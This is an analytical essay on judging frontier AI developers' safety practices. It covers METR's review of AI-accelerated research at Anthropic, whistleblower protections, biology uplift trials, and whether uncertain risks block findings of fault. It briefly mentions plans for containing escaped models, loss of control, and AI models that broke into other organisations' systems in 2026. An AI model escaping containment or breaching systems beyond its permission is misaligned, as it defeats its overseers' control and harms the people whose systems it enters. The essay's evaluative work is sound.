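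METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains. In October Anthropic began expanding METR's access by giving six of its staff company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

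Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. Scores on one combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

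An insider's impression can also be far from the quantity an assessor wants. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, so their project won't necessarily finish 12 times sooner.

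METR's most pointed finding concerns Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling caused by AI would have met the threshold at which Anthropic recommends SL4. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." One indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

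METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic's August wording may still have been literally correct. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and things such as hiring account for the rest. If research is twice as fast overall, AI's contribution is a factor of roughly 1.8. The fault was that the public version sounded more certain than the private one, and readers could not have known this for nearly three months. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), for example, simply repeated the statement that research was not yet twice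 as fast.

METR does well on most of the six questions. It had documents as well as conversations, it gave numbers with ranges, and Anthropic's private report supported its main criticism. It doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. Its motives are more complicated, because it needs companies to keep letting it in. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations affected its process and some of its judgement calls. This would tend to make METR too gentle, so its criticisms deserve more trust than its reassurances.

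In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and overly coarse questions. An employee who made the same criticism might have risked their career.

Pressure affected METR's report through redaction. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is a large advantage over an anonymous source, whose omissions readers can't see. Even so, readers must take METR's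 word for much of the argument, and METR adds that the hidden evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee describing colleagues' work, was less cautious than METR itself and wrote that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's "plausible" should count for more, because it reflects the judgement of the people who examined the data. Mowshowitz also passes on a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the redacted evidence without competitors seeing it, provided they kept it confidential.

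Selection is a problem for METR too, because it can only report in this depth on companies that invite it. A developer that admits evaluators risks looking worse than one that keeps them out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives public accountability as its reason for accepting that risk. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's pilot earlier in the year, but the detailed evidence about a misleading public report concerns only Anthropic, so it can't show that Anthropic is less candid than the others.

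### What the law allows the public to hear

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and few of the practices in question are illegal. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. Since January 2026, it has protected certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give regular updates to anyone who uses it.

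The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. The protection applies to reports made to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not to those made to newspapers or on social media. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised and aggregated annual summary.

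A regulator may therefore learn much that an outside assessor never sees. This confidentiality is defensible, since some details would help attackers or competitors, and the 2024 letter accepted that staff should first use a confidential process if an adequate one exists. But a company can have an excellent whistleblowing policy, and score well for it in the governance section of the AI Safety Index, while the public hears nothing of the concerns staff raise. Staff who own shares have another reason to stay silent now that Anthropic is a listed company and OpenAI is preparing to become one.

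### Danger is not the same as a refused precaution

Most of these warnings are about how dangerous the models are. In the practicability test, greater danger increases the benefit of any measure that would reduce it, so a company should be willing to spend more. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is close to right, a safeguard that removed even a small part of the risk would be worth an enormous sum. But the estimate doesn't identify such a safeguard or show that anyone rejected one.

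Leike's complaint about computing power came closer to showing that a developer did less than was practicable. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised research on controlling superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, so it evidently considered that much practicable. If the team later went short, OpenAI withheld computing power that it had judged worth providing. Leike's public posts didn't say how much the team had asked for or received, and he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of its computing power that the team received during that period.

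Adler has also become more specific since 2025. He is now chief scientist at Guidelight AI Standards, which graded five developers on whether they had published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, and Meta showed no evidence of a plan, according to ZURB. Adler described a developer without a public plan as "winging it". That goes too far, because a company may have a private plan. Lawyers give companies a reason to keep plans private, since breaking a specific public promise could lead to a claim for deceptive marketing. Still, writing a plan costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a company worried about lawsuits could show its plan to an evaluator such as METR instead of publishing it.

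An insider warning would be most useful if it recorded the details of a specific decision. For example, it might record that on a certain date a security team asked that copying the model weights require a second approval, that the team expected this to slow research by 2%, and that a named executive refused because of a launch. An assessor could then check the measure, the date and the expected delay, and ask the company for its side. In *Edwards*, the mine owner had to produce figures like these. Apart from the AI companies themselves, almost no one but their employees has such figures, and none of the public warnings since 2024 has included a full set.

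## Whether the risks are too uncertain for a finding

A sceptic can accept all the evidence about jailbreaks, weight security and escaped models and still deny that it supports a finding of fault. The argument has three steps:

1. The practicability test weighs the cost of a safeguard against the risk it removes.
2. The risk removed depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and nobody can estimate that.
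3. So nobody can show that the cost of any safeguard is proportionate, and no critic can show that a developer was wrong to leave one out.

### Why the probabilities are unreliable

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for the second step in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They examine three ways of estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction and reject all of them.

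No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough for us to estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government, so estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement and differ enormously.

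In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero, a gap that Narayanan and Kapoor put at a factor of at least 100.

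A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who rates one-in-a-million dangers as one in a hundred could therefore keep an excellent record for life.

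This argument is convincing about extinction, but it doesn't establish the sceptic's third step. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using such forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help companies make their own decisions. They argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A critic's finding that a developer did too little doesn't limit anyone's freedom. But a regulator that enforced the finding would have to give the developer the kind of justification Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

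The practicability test also depends on how much one measure changes the chance of a finite harm, such as a large cyberattack or a disease outbreak, not on the probability of extinction. Researchers can measure parts of that change, such as how often a classifier stops an attack. But a safeguard can't remove more risk than exists, so some of the uncertainty about the total risk also applies to the safeguard's benefit.

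The uncertainty varies by harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, which shows that this can happen. The argument that the risks are too uncertain is much stronger for biological weapons and for losing control of AI altogether, since neither has a comparable example.

### What the uplift trials found

Biology is where researchers have tried hardest to replace guesses with measurements, using uplift trials.

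*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five harmless tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet. Neither group received instructions for the tasks.

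Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on this, the trial's main measure. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

But a trial with only nine successes can't detect much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results favoured the models slightly. More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

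The experiment also gives the sceptic some reason to doubt forecasts about 2100. Before the results came in, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They were badly wrong, even though the experiment would be over within months.

The UK AI Security Institute got a very different result when it asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for people with only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean that about 54% of the model group did, which is 2.7 times as many, not 4.7 times.

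Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found a large effect on work done at a computer. Novices answered difficult biology questions 4.16 times as accurately with models as without. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. But the study had only 57 participants, and 10 of them did all the written and multiple-choice work.

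These results can all be true, because writing good instructions is only one of the things a novice has to do. In the invented figures above, 20% of people produce a feasible protocol without a model and 54% do so with one. If a tenth of the people with a feasible protocol can carry it out, 2% succeed without a model and 5.4% with one. In groups the size of those in the laboratory trial, that would be one or two people without a model and four with one, a difference that such a trial would usually miss. The difference could still matter if enough people tried.

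The division between written tasks and laboratory work isn't entirely clear. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between model use and performance in the one task where they could look for it. The institute's report gives no numbers, and people who ask a model more questions may simply be more determined, so Hong and colleagues' published trial deserves more weight.

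### How quickly the trials age

The two 2026 papers tested models from mid-2025, and the institute's report covers models released up to October 2025. Developers have released several generations since.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial to see where participants had gone wrong. They concentrated on a task in which participants had to choose the right genetic material before assembling it. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as though participants knew what to do but lacked the manual skill.

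A closer reading showed that only 29 of them had used both the right material and the right method. The success rate among people who had a chance of succeeding was therefore up to 41%, instead of 21%. The 29 may have been better in the laboratory, though, so the others might not have done as well with the right material. Models had often given bad advice about the choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They conclude that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

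Some biologists never thought attackers' inexperience was much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but their claim is still an opinion. In the 2025 trial, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. An attacker could take longer, but would also have to obtain the materials and equipment that the trial supplied.

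Developers' newer tests mostly examine what a model can do by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. These tests are closer to real laboratory work than exam questions, but they don't involve novices. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models and more participants or easier tasks would do more to settle the argument than another benchmark.

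The sceptic's case also gets stronger as the trials get older. If open-weight models lag behind closed ones by as little as the UK institute estimated, anyone can now download a model roughly as capable as those in the 2025 trial. Even if mid-2025 models gave a large uplift, that would then be a poor reason to put safeguards on a closed model today. None of these trials measured how much more help the newest closed models give.

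### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls this situation an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait may leave society exposed. The report warns equally against both mistakes and recommends no particular policy, though people often cite the dilemma as an argument for acting early.

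The report gives a reason to doubt that waiting will resolve the uncertainty. Researchers who study how well AI helps people make weapons risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could help an attacker. So they test harmless substitutes and disagree about how well these represent real weapons work. Much of the relevant information is also classified. Better trials will narrow the range of estimates, but in five years the sceptic could probably still object that the risks are too uncertain for a finding.

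Developers did not wait. Bengio and colleagues describe three decisions from 2025:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping with weapons.
- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as "High capability" in biology, as a precaution and without "definitive evidence".
- Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

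Anthropic relied partly on its own uplift trials, which Zhang and colleagues point out had only about 8 to 10 participants. In 2026 OpenAI made a similar judgement about cyberattacks, and Anthropic made one about the speeding up of AI research.

These decisions are not estimates of probability. Advertising is unlikely to be the main explanation for them, since the safeguards cost money and annoyed some users, although a company may not mind customers hearing that its product is powerful. All three developers added protection because they could not rule out a danger, so in practice they rejected the sceptic's third step.

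Claude Opus 4 was among the models that gave novices no significant advantage in the 2025 trial, but this doesn't show that Anthropic wasted its effort. Anthropic didn't have that result in May 2025, and the result doesn't exclude a substantial advantage. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

Safety regulation also tends to favor precaution when risks are uncertain. At the United Nations' 1992 environment summit, governments agreed in the Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. HSE is similarly cautious, preferring sound engineering to arguments that a disaster is improbable. The UK AI Security Institute writes of the possibility of losing control of AI, "Though uncertain, the severity of this outcome means it warrants close attention."

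None of this establishes how much a developer should spend. "Close attention" could mean a research team or a halt to training, and the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures, which are hard to identify when the risk itself is uncertain. Precaution does settle which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the British test, the duty-holder must show gross disproportion, so unresolved doubt counts against the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI.

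Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof, and the right answer probably depends on the measure. A developer creates the risk, profits from it and holds most of the evidence, while many of the people in danger never agreed to it, so it seems fair to ask the developer to justify leaving out a classifier. But a government that wants to forbid people to publish or use a model should have to give its reasons first.

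Developers are also partly responsible for the uncertainty. The AI Safety Index reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its latest flagship model. The industry deserves some credit because the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the 2025 laboratory trial. But a company that could afford such a trial and chose not to run one has a weak case for objecting that its model's risks are unknown.

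### Working backwards from the cost

An assessor can partly work around the missing probabilities by starting from a safeguard's cost and calculating how much it must reduce the risk to be obligatory. For the imaginary developer, cheap classifiers became obligatory if they cut the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 20,000, counting computing alone, or by about 1 in 11,200 on the fuller cost. The assessor then has to judge only whether the real reduction is larger or smaller than that.

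Uplift trials help with this judgement. If misuse by novices is the only danger, then

reduction in yearly probability = *p* × (*u* − 1) × *s*

where *p* is the yearly chance that novices cause the disaster without a model, *u* is how many times likelier it becomes with an unprotected model, and *s* is the share of that extra risk that the safeguard removes. Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *s* is a half; both figures are invented. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core laboratory tasks taken together, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35.

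| Uplift (*u*) | Yearly reduction | Required on computing cost alone? | Required on the fuller cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | None | No | No |
| 1.32 (central estimate for mid-2025 models) | 1 in 62,500 | No | No |
| 2.35 (top of the range) | About 1 in 14,800 | Yes | No |
| 4 (a possible later model) | About 1 in 6,700 | Yes | Yes |

On these figures, mid-2025 models gave too little help to make even the cheap classifiers obligatory, but a later model might give enough. The result depends just as much on *p*. If *p* were 1 in 100,000, a fourfold uplift would still not be enough. The method therefore still depends on unknown probabilities.

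Its advantage is that people who disagree about a probability may still agree about whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose informed estimates of how much a safeguard reduces a risk run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold spread like the one in the forecasting tournament. Everyone can agree that the developer must adopt the safeguard if the threshold is 1 in 200,000, and that it need not if the threshold is 1 in 300. The uncertainty prevents a finding only when the threshold falls inside the range of estimates, as it would for the cheap classifiers.

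A cheap measure needs less proof than an expensive one, but it still needs some. A hundred measures that each added 1% to the original computing bill would double it, and the later ones would have less risk left to remove. The safest choices are measures worth having even if no catastrophe would occur. Keeping model weights off laptops protects a company's most valuable trade secret, and isolating dangerous tests keeps the company from breaking into a stranger's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and these safeguards would meet the same standard for companies.

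### When caution goes too far

People who work backwards from the cost can exploit the method by assuming a larger harm. If they assume $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, the threshold for the cheap classifiers falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million, and no experiment could show that a safeguard's effect is smaller than that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

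An assessor can guard against this by counting only harms that someone can trace step by step from the model to the damage, and by asking for evidence that the safeguard interrupts one of those steps. The assessor should also be as willing to imagine harms from the safeguard as harms from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate such risks. Both they and people who are confident that restrictions would reduce the risk have to answer that question.

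Safeguards can hurt people. Bengio and colleagues note that some abilities useful for making biological weapons are also useful in medical research, and that broad limits on cyber tools could slow defenders. The British test can give bad results here if an assessor applies it mechanically. Suppose a filter would prevent 10 expected deaths a year from misuse but delay medical research enough to cause 20. With a disproportion factor of 10, the filter would appear to be required, because the 20 deaths it causes are fewer than 10 times the 10 it prevents.

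The factor is meant to stop a company from treating its own money and trouble as equal to other people's safety, so it makes no sense to apply it when other people's lives are at stake on both sides. An assessor should first subtract the harm a safeguard causes from the harm it prevents, and apply the factor only to what is left. This changes little for a classifier that wrongly refuses one request in 2,000, but it could reverse the conclusion about keeping a useful model from everyone for a year.

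Even a safeguard that does more good than harm might be a poor use of money. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence today and should become central to managing AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on controlling who has them. This follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

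Bengio and colleagues give examples of such defences. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, health services can stockpile vaccines, and hospitals can keep offline backups in case of a cyberattack. These measures still work when the attacker uses an open-weight model, which no safeguard at Anthropic or OpenAI can prevent. Many would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so they would be worth having even if AI added very little risk.

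But the evidence for resilience is thin too. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete research on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. Because the benefits are spread across society, no single organisation has much reason to pay for these measures. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint resilience fund of $2 million, which is tiny for companies of their size. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience. This could matter far more, depending on how much of the money goes to that work.

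A government with a fixed budget should ask whether vaccines would save more lives than AI regulation. But for a developer, the chance to save more lives elsewhere is a weak excuse for omitting a safeguard. Under the British test, a mine owner could not have justified leaving a roof unsupported by arguing that the money would save more lives in a hospital. The excuse is even weaker if the developer doesn't spend the money it saves on resilience.

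The two approaches also depend on each other, because resilience takes time to build and strong safeguards provide some of that time. Kapoor and colleagues favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" and accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. Their argument supports spending more on resilience, but it doesn't justify dropping a cheap classifier.

### Which findings survive

The sceptic is right to reject any finding that rests mainly on an estimate of the chance of extinction. Nobody can show from such an estimate that a company should have stopped developing AI, kept a model from the public indefinitely or moved its whole research operation onto an isolated network. These measures are expensive, some would hurt people who benefit from the models, and the estimates used to justify them differ by a factor of 100 or more. The measures might still be wise, but a critic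 can't prove that a developer was at fault for not taking them.

The argument also weakens the case for safeguards against abilities already available in models that anyone can download. These abilities include much of the biological help that mid-2025 models could give.

Some safeguards are moderately burdensome, such as a launch delay of a month or two, access for vetted users only, or security designed to stop most state hackers. For these, whether the risks are too uncertain for a finding depends on what testers have found in the particular model. Anthropic had good grounds for restricting Mythos Preview without relying on a forecast, because the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws. Where testers have found nothing comparable, a finding against a developer that released its model normally would be premature.

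Uncertainty about the risks barely weakens findings about basic weight security, or about isolating and monitoring dangerous tests. These measures prevent thefts and break-ins that are harmful in themselves, and the incidents of 2026 showed that containment failures are a real danger. Nor does uncertainty weaken a finding that a developer should run uplift trials, since it is the reason for running them.

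Although classifiers are inexpensive, a developer could reasonably have doubted that they were worth the cost for a model no more helpful than those of mid-2025. That doubt is harder to defend for a newer model that outperforms anything attackers can download, especially if the same classifiers cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It is hardest to defend for a company that has already acted on the danger. Google DeepMind added safeguards in 2025 because a model had come close to the company's chemical and biological threshold, so it can't easily argue that the chemical risk from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, was too speculative to justify defences that two of its rivals already had.
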